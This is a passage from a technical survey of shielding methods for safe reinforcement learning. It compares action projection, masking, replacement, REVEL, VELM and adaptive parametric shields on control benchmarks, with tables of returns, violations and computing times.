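| Projection | 4.6 | −30 to −7.5 |
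| Masking | 3.1 | −30 to −5.6 |

Projection leaves the rod on the edge of the safe set, so the agent has to push back hard at the next timestep. Krasowski and colleagues noticed this in their experiments, where a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly left the agent with very little choice. Masking has a worse problem in this example because no range centred on zero is safe at the next timestep, so the formula no longer applies. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) extends continuous masking to more general convex sets. It reports that, with this masking, PPO learned from fewer timesteps and reached a better final policy, but needed more computation.

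### What the agent learns from a corrected action

An agent learns from records of its actions and their results. If projection changes a torque of 20 to 4.6, the record could contain either number. Krasowski and colleagues tested four options for what to record.

| Option | What the agent learns from |
|---|---|
| Naive | 20, with the reward that 4.6 earned |
| Penalty | 20, with that reward minus a penalty |
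| Safe action | 4.6, with the reward it earned |
| Both | one "penalty" record and one "safe action" record |

With the naive record, as with Alshiekh and colleagues' post-posed shields, the agent has no reason to stop proposing 20. Adding a penalty gives it one. The penalty can be the same for every intervention or grow with the size of the correction.

The safe-action record describes what physically happened, which suits off-policy algorithms such as DQN and DDPG because they can learn from actions regardless of what chose them. PPO is on-policy, so its updates assume that the current policy chose the actions. A policy that proposes torques around 20 would hardly ever choose 4.6, so these records can distort its updates. In the benchmark, they clearly damaged PPO's training.

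The corrections also change how often the agent tries each safe action. Projection makes it try actions on the boundary of the safe set far more often than actions inside it. Random replacement spreads the corrected actions evenly over the safe set, which adds exploration. Masking keeps the shape of the policy's distribution.

### The benchmark

The quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. It has six state variables and two actions, and its dynamics are linearised around the hovering position. For each task, Krasowski and colleagues computed a control invariant set before training and used it for all three corrections. During training, the shield computes every state the system could reach in the next timestep and checks that they all lie in the set.

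The experiments used five learning algorithms: DQN, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a list of actions, TD3 (a more stable successor to DDPG) and SAC (soft actor-critic, which also rewards the policy for varying its actions). Each configuration had ten training runs, each lasting 60,000 timesteps on the pendulum or 200,000 on the quadrotor.

No shielded agent broke the safety property during training or afterwards. The unverified baselines broke it during training on both tasks. In 30 test episodes on the quadrotor after training, the baselines for continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC had mean violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96. The discrete PPO baseline had no violations, and its average reward of −0.11 matched the highest among its shielded versions.

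The pendulum hardly separates the methods. Its motor is three times as strong as gravity's greatest pull on the rod, unlike the weak motor in Gymnasium's swing-up task, and almost every final policy scored around −0.1. The baselines had no violations in the pendulum's test episodes either. The ranking therefore depends on the quadrotor, where the final policies earned these average rewards (closer to zero is better):

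| Algorithm | Random replacement | Random replacement, with penalty | Projection | Projection, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| DQN | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| SAC | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

Without a penalty, random replacement averaged −0.18 over the five algorithms and projection −0.24. Replacement intervened less often. With SAC, for example, it intervened on 5% of timesteps, compared with 52% for projection. Masking gave TD3 its best result, −0.16, but scored only −0.43 with continuous PPO. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that replacement performs best on average and that a penalty helps. They advise against projection unless a suitable formulation already exists, partly because small numerical errors sometimes left the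 optimisation problem without a solution.

### How far two hovering tasks support the ranking

Replacement's lead over projection comes mostly from discrete PPO. Without that algorithm, the gap between the averages falls from 0.056 to 0.018, which is small compared with standard deviations that reach 0.10 in some of the remaining configurations. Projection was ahead with continuous PPO and no penalty. The lead is also specific to random replacement. Replacement with the fail-safe controller did better than projection with continuous PPO and DQN, the same with discrete PPO, and slightly worse with TD3 and SAC. The penalty improved projection for four of the five algorithms but replacement for only two.

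The tasks probably also favour replacement. In both, the agent has to hold a position near the middle of the safe set, so moving away from the boundary usually helps with the task too. A delivery robot that has to pass close to an obstacle would gain much less from random safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues call for more complex benchmarks before anyone makes stronger claims about which approach is best.

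There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that any such ranking is permanent. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a perfect shield, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone. The paper treats the shield as part of the environment. Every safe policy is still available there and earns the same reward as before. Proposing unsafe actions can't earn more than the best safe policy does, because the shield replaces them with safe ones. The best policy in the shielded environment, run with its shield, is therefore as good as the best safe policy in the original one, whichever safe actions the shield substitutes. In experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a collection of safety benchmarks, the shielded agents had no violations during training and eventually matched or beat the unshielded ones.

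The theorem requires the largest possible control invariant set, which usually can't be obtained because of over-approximation. It also doesn't cover the masking formula above, because shrinking the safe range to between −4.6 and 4.6 makes a torque of −10 unavailable. Finally, it describes an algorithm that has converged and doesn't give the number of timesteps that takes, so two corrections with the same optimum can still differ a great deal over 200,000 timesteps.

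### Gradients that vanish at the shield

One cause of such differences is that projection can turn different unsafe actions into the same safe action. In the pendulum example, torques of 5, 20 and 30 all become 4.6 and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. TD3 improves its policy by following the slope of the critic, the network that scores actions. An accurate critic gives all three torques the same score, so the slope at 20 is zero and does not move the policy towards a smaller torque. With two or more action variables, only the slope perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set disappears, so the policy can still improve along the boundary.

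Another approach makes the projection the last layer of the policy and differentiates through it, so that the learner takes account of the shield directly. But this makes action aliasing more harmful. By the chain rule, the gradient contains the factor

d(executed torque) / d(proposed torque)

which is exactly zero for any proposal above 4.6. If the shield belongs to the environment instead, the critic has to learn the flat region from data, and its errors usually leave some slope to follow. In tests with TD3, Markgraf and colleagues found that differentiating through the shield gave a slightly better return on a pendulum but lowered it from −49 to −66 on a quadrotor. With A2C, an on-policy algorithm whose critic scores states instead of actions, they prove that the two approaches produce identical updates.

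The experiments also tested two remedies for the vanishing gradient. One adds the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions to the policy's loss, which pulls proposals to the boundary of the safe set but no further. The other trains a second critic to predict the sum of future distance penalties, so the policy can also learn to stay well inside the safe set. With the better remedy for each task, differentiating through the shield matched or beat treating the shield as part of the environment and adding a penalty, but it took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long to run.

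Losing the gradient matters most directly when the simulator is also differentiable, because the learner can then compute the gradient of the reward through the physics and the shield instead of estimating it with a critic. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) trained agents this way in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using SHAC, an algorithm designed for differentiable simulators. On the pendulum, two of ten runs with projection never converged, compared with one of ten without a shield. They attribute the extra failure to the lost gradient, but a difference of one run is weak evidence. All ten runs converged with a ray mask, which moves every action towards the centre of the safe set and so never cuts the gradient off completely. In the masking example above, the gradient is multiplied by 4.6/30, or about 0.15. On the quadrotor, the average return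 was −157 without a shield, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding the distance term to the loss brought projection level with unshielded training.

The results for the other algorithms in that study were very different. Projection improved PPO's return on the pendulum from −596 to −10 but reduced SAC's from −14 to −1,083. In Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, SAC scored the same on the pendulum with projection as with replacement. The effect of a correction therefore seems to depend heavily on the details of the set-up, even on one simple task.

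### When an intervention penalty hurts

Penalties only partly helped Könighofer and colleagues' informed shields, and Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties can make an agent considerably worse. They used a penalty equal to a weight times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. Besides the pendulum and quadrotor, they tested a "seeker", which must take the shortest route to a goal with an obstacle always in the way, and an energy system with a battery and a heat pump. The table gives average returns when the shield is part of the environment.

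| Task and algorithm | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, TD3 | −11.5 | −13.2 | −45.5 |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 | −32.9 | −156.4 |
| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 | −49.8 | −42.8 |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 | −50.5 | −51.5 |
| Seeker, TD3 | −34.2 | −34.2 | −48.1 |
| Seeker, A2C | −19.5 | −22.0 | −56.1 |
| Energy system, TD3 | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.9 |
| Energy system, A2C | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.4 |

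The quadrotor results agree with Krasowski and colleagues. On the pendulum, A2C gained a lot from a small penalty, while TD3 rarely triggered the shield and so had little to gain. The seeker's best route passes close to the obstacles, where a penalty works against the task. At a penalty weight of 2.0, interventions with A2C rose from 57 to 100 per episode. The weight therefore needs tuning for each task and algorithm, and every extra training run takes more timesteps.

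### Computing time

Krasowski and colleagues discuss how the computation grows but report no measured times. A fail-safe controller needs the least computation because the shield needs only one safe action, however many actions there are. Masking a list of actions requires checking each one, and projection requires solving an optimisation problem whenever the proposed action is unsafe.

Walter and colleagues measured the computing overhead on their pendulum over 10,000 timesteps. Training with projection took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long as training without a shield, depending on the algorithm, and training with the ray mask took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long. They used general-purpose optimisation software and expect custom solvers to be faster. With PPO, projection provided safety and led to a policy with far higher reward, but it converged in roughly the same number of timesteps as unshielded training,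 about 80,000.

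## A shield that is rebuilt and re-proved as the agent learns (REVEL)

The shields described so far follow the same rules throughout training, so an overcautious one keeps restricting the agent however much it has learned. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduces REVEL ("reinforcement learning with verified exploration"), which replaces its shield several times during training and proves each new one safe before the agent uses it.

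REVEL pairs the neural network with a much simpler policy, proves the simple policy safe, and uses that proof to determine when the network may act. It never verifies the network itself. Anderson and colleagues ruled out doing so every few thousand timesteps because the best tools available in 2020 failed to verify even one of their networks within half an hour.

### How the simple policy supervises the network

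The combined policy has three parts: the network f, the simple policy g, which serves as the shield, and an inductive invariant φ for g. REVEL also needs a worst-case model, P#, which gives the set of all states that could follow a given state and action. In state s, the combined policy takes the action

f(s) if every state in P#(s, f(s)) lies inside φ, and g(s) otherwise

If the agent is inside φ, it stays there in both cases. In the first case the shield checks this directly, and in the second it follows from the proof about g. Since φ contains no unsafe states, the agent is always safe. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so training can change the network without requiring a new proof. As with other shields, the guarantee covers only the combination of network and shield.

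The agent can only visit states inside φ, so a cautious shield can limit what it learns. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry, and the simple policy brakes at 2 m/s². The car needs 20²/(2 × 2) = 100 metres to stop, so the shield takes over from the network at about that distance unless the network has already begun to brake. A simple policy that brakes at 5 m/s² needs only 40 metres, so its invariant is larger and the network can drive freely for another 60 metres.

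### Lifting, updating and projecting

The designer supplies the first shield and its invariant by hand. REVEL then repeats three steps.

The lift step trains a network to imitate the current shield and combines the two under the rule above. The new network behaves much like the shield at first, so it is safe but usually not very good at the task.

The update step improves the network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The shield and invariant do not change during this step, so the combined policy remains safe after every update.

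The project step searches for a new shield that behaves as much like the combined policy as possible and that the verifier can prove safe. The next lift starts from this shield. As the algorithm is written, the network therefore has to relearn anything that the new shield cannot express.

Shields in REVEL are piecewise linear: they divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries and apply a separate linear rule in each. For a pendulum, one such rule might be

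torque = −(12.05 × angle + 5.87 × angular velocity)

which is a rule that *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* found in 2019. To improve a shield, the project step cuts one region in two and fits a new safe rule to each half. It keeps the change if the new shield is closer to the combined policy than the best one so far.

Fitting a rule normally means adjusting its coefficients by gradient descent, but this could easily produce an unsafe rule. REVEL therefore starts by drawing a box around the current coefficients, for example from 11 to 13 for the first and from 5 to 7 for the second. It searches the box for unsafe rules, trims the box to exclude them, and repeats until it can prove that every remaining rule is safe. Then it takes a gradient step. If the step ends outside the box, REVEL moves the coefficients to the nearest point inside. It then draws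 a new box for the next step. REVEL only has to verify a narrow strip of rules along the gradient's path, which is much easier than finding every safe rule in advance.

REVEL's proofs use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. The set might be a box of states, and the verifier uses the policy and the worst-case model to compute where the box can move at each step, much as in the B1 example. If the box never includes an unsafe state, the rule is safe.

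### The hand-built worst-case model

Anderson and colleagues built a worst-case model by hand for each benchmark, based on its physics. To keep verification feasible, they made the models piecewise linear and replaced curved functions with upper and lower bounds. For example, sin θ lies between 0.958θ and θ when the angle θ is between 0 and 0.5 radians. The verifier can then treat any value between these two lines as possible. This over-approximation makes the shield slightly more cautious than necessary.

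The model must be conformant, and it stays fixed throughout training. Anderson and colleagues list this as a limitation, since the agent's experience could show that the model is too pessimistic or wrong. Some environments are also hard to model by hand, which is why Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) left REVEL out of their tests with moving obstacles in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

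The guarantee in the experiments is also weaker than the one in the algorithm. An inductive invariant covers all future timesteps, but for each benchmark Anderson and colleagues proved only that the policy, starting from any state in φ, cannot break the property within a fixed number of timesteps, T. This covers a whole episode only if T is at least as long as the episode, which could last 100 or 200 timesteps.

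### What the regret bound says about frequent shield use

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which here means how much worse REVEL's shields are, on average, than the best possible shield. After N rounds of lifting, updating and projecting, the expected regret is at most of the order of

σ·√(1/N + ε) + β + L·ζ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, ε the error in the project step, β the bias from sampling, and L how sharply the gradient of the cost can change. The probability that the shield overrides the network at any given timestep is at most ζ.

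More rounds reduce the first term but not L·ζ. If the shield keeps overriding the network often, the bound allows a permanent gap between REVEL's shields and the best one. This is because a timestep on which the shield acts contributes nothing to the network's gradient, since the action would have been the same whatever the network proposed. The same happens when projection turns several unsafe torques into one safe torque.

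The published proof of this part includes a term that does not shrink as ζ falls, so it does not quite establish the result. The result follows from a simpler argument. The gradient REVEL uses differs from the true one only by the contribution of the shielded timesteps, so if no timestep can contribute more than M, the difference is at most ζ·M.

The bound is only a rough guide to practice. It assumes that the cost is a convex function of the policy, which is not generally true in reinforcement learning, and actual regret may be much lower than this upper limit. The experiments also used only five new shields per run, and at N = 5 the part of the first term that depends on N is still 45% of its starting value.

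### Results on ten benchmarks

The ten benchmarks include continuous versions of mountain car and pendulum. In mountain car, the car must not go over the crest of the left-hand hill, and in pendulum, the angular velocity must stay within a limit. In four road tasks, a car must reach a destination without speeding, and in three others, a robot or car must get past or around an obstacle. The last is adaptive cruise control, where the agent follows another car as closely as possible without hitting it.

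Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with DDPG, CPO and a version of REVEL that keeps its first shield throughout. DDPG is a close unverified baseline because REVEL's code builds on the same implementation. DDPG's reward included a penalty for violations. The table gives the time REVEL spent on updates and the average number of violations per training run for DDPG and CPO.

| Benchmark | Timesteps | Network updates | Shield updates | DDPG violations | CPO violations |
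|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 200,000 | 1,900 s | 5,315 s | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pendulum | 100,000 | 1,292 s | 113 s | 92.4 | 9,906 |
| Cruise control | 100,000 | 1,097 s | 56 s | 4 | 673 |
| Road | 100,000 | 954 s | 9,401 s | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 100,000 | 1,015 s | 19,492 s | 113.4 | 70.8 |
| Noisy road | 100,000 | 962 s | 12,793 s | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 |
| Noisy road, 2D | 100,000 | 935 s | 25,514 s | 107.4 | 0 |
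| Obstacle off the route | 400,000 | 4,332 s | 27,818 s | 12.4 | 1.0 |
| Obstacle on the route | 400,000 | 4,365 s | 21,661 s | 96 | 118.6 |
| Car racing | 400,000 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s | 4,956.2 | 22.4 |

The paper reports that shield synthesis takes 87% of the time on average, excluding the pendulum and cruise control benchmarks. Its average share over all ten benchmarks is about 71%. Its share of the total time summed over all ten is still 87%, because pendulum and cruise control took so little time.

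Training took two hours on mountain car and 23 minutes on the pendulum. REVEL built five shields in each run, but each shield took about 18 minutes for mountain car and 23 seconds for the pendulum. Anderson and colleagues attribute the fast updates on pendulum and cruise control to their relatively simple safety properties. This makes sense for the pendulum, where torque directly changes the angular velocity that the property limits. In mountain car, the property concerns position, which the engine affects only through velocity. A bad action may therefore take many timesteps to cause a violation, and the verifier has to track the car's motion through all of them.

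However, simple properties cannot fully explain the differences in shield update time. The basic road task also just limits a speed, yet its updates took 9,401 seconds. Updates for cruise control, whose property concerns the distance between two cars, took only 56 seconds. The number of regions in the shield and the amount of trimming probably matter too, but the paper reports only total times.

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property on eight of the ten benchmarks. CPO is designed for safe exploration, and Anderson and colleagues lowered its tolerance for violations from 25 to 1, but it still had more violations than DDPG on five benchmarks. They give no violation counts for REVEL and rely on its proofs, which rule out violations as long as the worst-case model is correct.

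The benefit of the proofs varied a lot between benchmarks. On the pendulum, less than two minutes of shield updates removed the 92 violations that DDPG averaged per run. On mountain car, DDPG had no violations, so 5,315 seconds of shield updates provided a guarantee without reducing the count. Zero violations does not necessarily mean that an agent has learned to be safe, though, because an agent that never builds up much speed is unlikely to go over the left-hand hill. When Banerjee and colleagues ran TD3 on mountain car in 2024, it also had no violations, but its average return was −30, compared with more than 80 for the best methods.

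REVEL's policies matched or beat DDPG's on seven benchmarks. They beat CPO's on four and were slightly worse on two. REVEL did better than the version with a fixed shield on four benchmarks, by a very large margin on mountain car and noisy road. The agents' paths help explain why updating the shield can matter. With an obstacle on the route, the fixed-shield agent turned sharply where the shield intervened, while REVEL's agent went around smoothly. In cruise control, the fixed-shield agent slowed down first. REVEL's agent closed the gap faster and braked later, but still avoided a crash.

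On the other six benchmarks, rebuilding the shield brought no clear improvement, although it took hours on most of them. The size of any improvement also depends on the first shield, because a better one leaves less for the updates to improve.

### Verified linear controllers that stay fixed

Some researchers have had good results with linear shields that never change. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* finds its linear programs by imitating a network that is already trained, so its shield cannot make training safer. In 2019, finding the programs and proving them safe took 1,107 seconds for a pendulum and 998 seconds for cartpole, slightly longer than training the networks. In 1,000 test runs on each task, the unshielded networks failed 60 times on the pendulum and 47 times on cartpole, and the shield prevented every failure. Out of five million actions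 on each task, the shield overrode the network 65 times on the pendulum and 1,799 times on cartpole.

Xiong and Jagannathan (2021), in *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compute the shield before training. They generate linear controllers for different conditions by varying the settings of LQR (linear-quadratic regulator), a standard control-theory method for steering a system towards a target state. They then search for a schedule that switches between these controllers every 100 timesteps, and use reachability analysis to check that the schedule keeps the system safe for 500 or 1,000 timesteps.

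During training, the shield allows the network's action if the next state is certain to be in the starting region. It also allows the action if the next state will differ from the one the verified controller would have reached by no more than the random disturbance the proof already covers. The difference then counts as disturbance, so the proof still applies.

Verification took 0.8 seconds on average for the pendulum and 1.2 seconds for cartpole. During training, PPO without a shield had 1,437 violations on the pendulum and 959 on cartpole, while the shielded agents had none. The shielded agents also earned more reward than plain PPO on 19 of 24 benchmarks. The largest system that Xiong and Jagannathan could verify, a stack of 32 helicopter models with 896 state variables, took 49 minutes on average.

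These times are not directly comparable with REVEL's, because the method handles only linear dynamics. For a nonlinear system, the designer has to use a linear approximation and count the error as extra disturbance. The approach is therefore far better suited to a pendulum that only has to stay near upright than to one that has to swing up from below.

Xiong and Jagannathan also object to building shields by imitation, which is how REVEL builds them. They argue that when the reward includes goals other than safety, a linear policy that imitates the network often cannot be verified. An LQR controller is easier to verify because its only purpose is to keep the system stable. But REVEL's results favour imitation, since a shield that imitates the network sometimes leads to a much better final policy. Which approach is better probably depends on whether the best behaviour for the task stays well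 inside the fixed shield's invariant.

### Work since 2020

The 2024 study by Banerjee and colleagues suggests that updating the shield is not always the best way to give the agent more freedom. They compared REVEL with model predictive shielding, which uses a fixed backup policy, such as braking to a halt. Before each action, this shield simulates the backup policy from the state the action would lead to, and allows the action if the backup could still bring the agent to safety. They also tested their own version, which plans a better recovery when the shield steps in. On mountain car, REVEL's average return was 11.4, compared with 85.1 for standard model predictive shielding and 81.2 for their version. REVEL's shield stepped in four times per episode, while the other two never did.

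Their own method beat REVEL on all five benchmarks used for the comparison, and standard model predictive shielding beat REVEL on four. REVEL's results varied widely between runs, and a rerun by the designers of a competing method may not show it at its best. Still, a fixed backup policy did very well here. The agent could enter any state from which the simulation showed that the backup would work, rather than having to stay inside an invariant computed in advance. The size of the region where the network can act may therefore matter more than whether the shield changes. However, shielding by simulation needs a perfect deterministic model, whereas REVEL's model only has to include every possible outcome.

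*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also finds that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of the verified invariant. On a harder version of cartpole, its agent had no violations but an average return of 30.7, compared with 152.0 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time.

Three of REVEL's designers, Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, also dropped the hand-built model in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022). Their method, SPICE, learns a model from experience, so its guarantee is statistical. On REVEL's ten benchmarks, SPICE had far fewer violations than CPO overall, but it still had 6 on mountain car and 1,211 on pendulum. Such counts depend heavily on the set-up. On mountain car, CPO had 3.6 violations per run in the 2020 REVEL paper and 2,374 in the 2022 paper, while on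 noisy road its count fell from more than 8,500 to none.

More recent methods update the shield from data. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts continuously as the agent explores. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) collects data for expanding the shield separately from data for certifying it.

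Verifying networks directly has also become much more practical since 2020. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the faster tools typically took one to eight seconds to check a property of a small aircraft collision-avoidance network. These checks cover a single step, whereas REVEL would need multi-step proofs, which Marzari and colleagues still describe as hard to scale. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) run this kind of multi-step analysis on graphics processors, fast enough to repeat it while a network trains.

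## Shields for environments whose dynamics are unknown (VELM and adaptive shields)

Most of the shields described so far need a model of the environment before training starts. Without one, the agent must learn the model from experience, and some of that experience may be dangerous. For example, a robot that has never walked on ice can't prove that crossing a frozen pond is safe, and trying to cross it to find out could damage the robot.

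*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* (Wang and Zhu, 2024) introduces VELM ("verified exploration based on learned models"). VELM first lets the agent explore once without a shield, despite this danger, and fits a model to what happened. It then uses that model to shield all later exploration.

### How VELM fits a model and builds a shield

VELM represents the environment with formulas. A technique called symbolic regression searches through expressions built from the state variables, the action, constants, the four arithmetic operations, sine and cosine, and looks for those that best predict the next state. In cartpole, with θ for the pole's angle, x' for the cart's velocity and u for the force, it found this rule for the next angular velocity:

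θ' − (0.029·u + (0.001·x' + 0.002·θ'² + 0.001·θ' − 0.02)·sin θ)·cos θ + 0.3·cos(θ − 1.58)

The rule looks odd but is fairly accurate. For a pole at rest and nearly upright, it adds about 0.32·θ to the angular velocity at each timestep, and the environment's real equations add 0.316·θ. It also predicts a tiny push of −0.003 on a perfectly upright pole, which doesn't exist. VELM allows for such errors by adding a margin ε to the formula f, so that the model gives a range of next states:

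F(s, a) = f(s, a) ± ε

The margin is just large enough to cover every transition recorded so far. If a later transition falls outside the range, VELM fits the formulas again.

VELM next trains the neural network inside the fitted model, using SAC. Like REVEL, it doesn't verify the network itself but imitates it with a simpler controller, here a linear one whose coefficients change at every timestep:

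action = k(t)·s + b(t)

This controller has to behave as much like the network as possible and pass a safety proof. The verifier, Flow*, computes a set of reachable states for each timestep until the end of the task. If any of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, VELM makes small random changes to the controller's coefficients, measures whether the overlap grows or shrinks, and adjusts them accordingly. It repeats this until there is no overlap.

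The resulting sets S0, S1, S2 and so on define the shield. At timestep t, the shield allows the network's action if the whole range F(s, a) lies inside one of the sets up to S(t+1). Otherwise it substitutes the linear controller's action, which takes the agent from its current set to the next one. The agent explores the real environment with this shield and adds the new transitions to its data, and then the cycle repeats.

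### Results on ten benchmarks

Wang and Zhu took six benchmarks from the REVEL and SPICE papers and added ordinary cartpole and three harder tasks. In the first, the agent earns more reward the further the cart moves from the centre, but must keep it within 0.9 units. In the second, it earns more the further the pole leans, up to a limit of 1.5 radians. The third is a model of a molecular network with seven variables, and it starts close to the unsafe region.

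The VELM paper compares its method with SAC without a shield, with SPICE, and with MBPPO-Lagrangian, a constrained method that limits violations only on average. It excludes CRABS, which learns a neural safety certificate, because CRABS completed only about ten episodes a day when tested. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Benchmark | Actions overridden, VELM | Actions overridden, SPICE | Fitting the model | Training the network | Building shields |
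|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7% | 0% | 6 s | 184 s | 17 s |
| Cruise control | 23% | 78% | 490 s | 616 s | 57 s |
| Obstacle off the route | 11% | 70% | 19 s | 657 s | 33 s |
| Obstacle on the route | 26% | 34% | 48 s | 662 s | 437 s |
| Road, 2D | 3% | 18% | 20 s | 884 s | 62 s |
| Car racing | 17% | 44% | 41 s | 648 s | 209 s |
| Cartpole | 12% | 81% | 21 s | 578 s | 177 s |
| Cartpole, moving outwards | 16% | 55% | 13 s | 302 s | 385 s |
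| Cartpole, leaning | 1% | 78% | 13 s | 311 s | 11 s |
| Molecular network | 49% | 79% | 48 s | 302 s | 808 s |

During training, VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe timesteps than SPICE overall, and it was safer than MBPPO-Lagrangian on every benchmark. VELM's violations almost stopped once its shield was in place. SPICE did worst on strongly nonlinear tasks such as cartpole. It approximates its learned model with a linear one before each action and looks only about five timesteps ahead, so it overrides many harmless actions and misses some dangerous ones.

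VELM's rewards were about as high as those of unshielded SAC on every benchmark except the molecular network, where the shield overrode almost half of the agent's actions. Wang and Zhu plot rewards and violations during training but do not tabulate them or the number of timesteps, so it is hard to say whether VELM also learned in fewer timesteps.

A complete run took between 3.5 and 19 minutes, and building shields took a little over a quarter of that time on average. REVEL's shield updates took hours on four of these tasks, but it ran on different hardware and probably trained for a different length of time.

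### Why a proof about the learned model can fail in reality

VELM's proof shows that the shielded agent is safe in any environment where every next state falls within the range F(s, a). Wang and Zhu also give a probabilistic version. If the chance of a next state outside the range is always less than δ, the agent is safe after t timesteps with probability at least

(1 − δ)^t

Even a small δ weakens the guarantee over a long episode. With δ at 0.1%, the guarantee after 200 timesteps is only 82%. A 99% guarantee would need a δ of about 0.005%. The paper's formula for the largest acceptable δ would allow almost any error rate on a task this long, probably because of a misprint.

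VELM also has no way of measuring δ. It chooses ε to cover the transitions it has recorded, which are the same ones it used to fit the formulas. Showing with 95% confidence that δ is below 0.005% would require about 60,000 fresh transitions, with none outside the range. Even then, the result would apply only to states and actions like those in the test, whereas the theorem requires the bound to hold everywhere. For example, formulas fitted to a car's behaviour on a dry road may predict its braking there very accurately but be wrong on ice.

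The low violation counts are good evidence that the fitted models were accurate enough for these ten simulated tasks, most of which follow the kind of short equations that symbolic regression is designed to find. But the counts are not evidence that the unshielded exploration at the start is safe. Wang and Zhu exclude the first policy from their definition of safe exploration because nothing is known about the environment at that point.

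### One proof for a whole family of models

A designer who knows the general form of the dynamics can avoid this unshielded phase. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a shield safe for every value of the unknown parameters within stated bounds. The agent starts with wide bounds and a cautious shield. As it takes measurements, the bounds tighten and the shield allows more actions, without a new proof.

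Their main example is a train that must stop before a fixed point. The agent commands an acceleration u, but the train's actual acceleration is θ·u + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. If B is the strongest braking the agent can command, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least

(lowest possible θ)·B − (highest possible φ)

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s and B is 1 m/s². If the agent knows only that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.1, it can count on a deceleration of just 0.5 m/s² and needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.05, it can count on 0.85 m/s² and needs 235 metres. The shield can then let the train keep its speed for another 165 metres.

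The designer writes the shield in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion, and proves it correct with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof must show that the shield always leaves at least one safe action, that the train stays within an inductive invariant, and that a safe state remains safe when the agent learns tighter bounds.

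Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. Feng and colleagues give the agent a safety budget, the total probability of failure they are willing to accept, and each update based on noisy measurements uses up part of it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing, but the shield stays in place and the agent can continue training. The agent stays safe throughout training with probability at least one minus the budget.

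Averaging several measurements gives a tighter bound at the same risk. In another version of the train problem, the slope of the track is unknown and varies from place to place. At a risk of one in ten million, a single measurement with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² needs a margin of 0.52 m/s², while the average of 25 needs only 0.10 m/s². However, measurements from further back are less informative about the slope under the train now. The agent learns how many to combine, and it combined fewer on irregular tracks with precise sensors than on smooth tracks with noisy ones.

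It has to choose the measurements without access to their values. Otherwise, it might keep only those that suggest a gentle slope, and the bound would be wrong more often than the budget allows.

The experiments compared this adaptive shield with a fixed one and with unshielded SAC. All three agents received the same measurements. The table gives the return after training and the number of crashes during training, averaged over three runs.

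| Task | Timesteps | Return, no shield | Return, fixed shield | Return, adaptive shield | Crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 80,000 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 400,000 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied, smooth tracks | 400,000 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 400,000 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
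| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 400,000 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash. The adaptive shield recovered most or all of the reward that the fixed one lost. The difference was greatest for the robot, which had to find a bridge in an unknown position. The fixed shield could never use the bridge's position, so it permanently kept the robot away from the river. With the adaptive shield, the robot learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it saw the bridge.

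Shielding took between 2% and 14% of training time, and a run of 400,000 timesteps typically lasted four to six hours. Human effort is harder to reduce. The four case studies required 32 separate proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. But someone must first write equations that cover the real system, choose starting bounds that contain the unknown values, and describe the sensor noise correctly.

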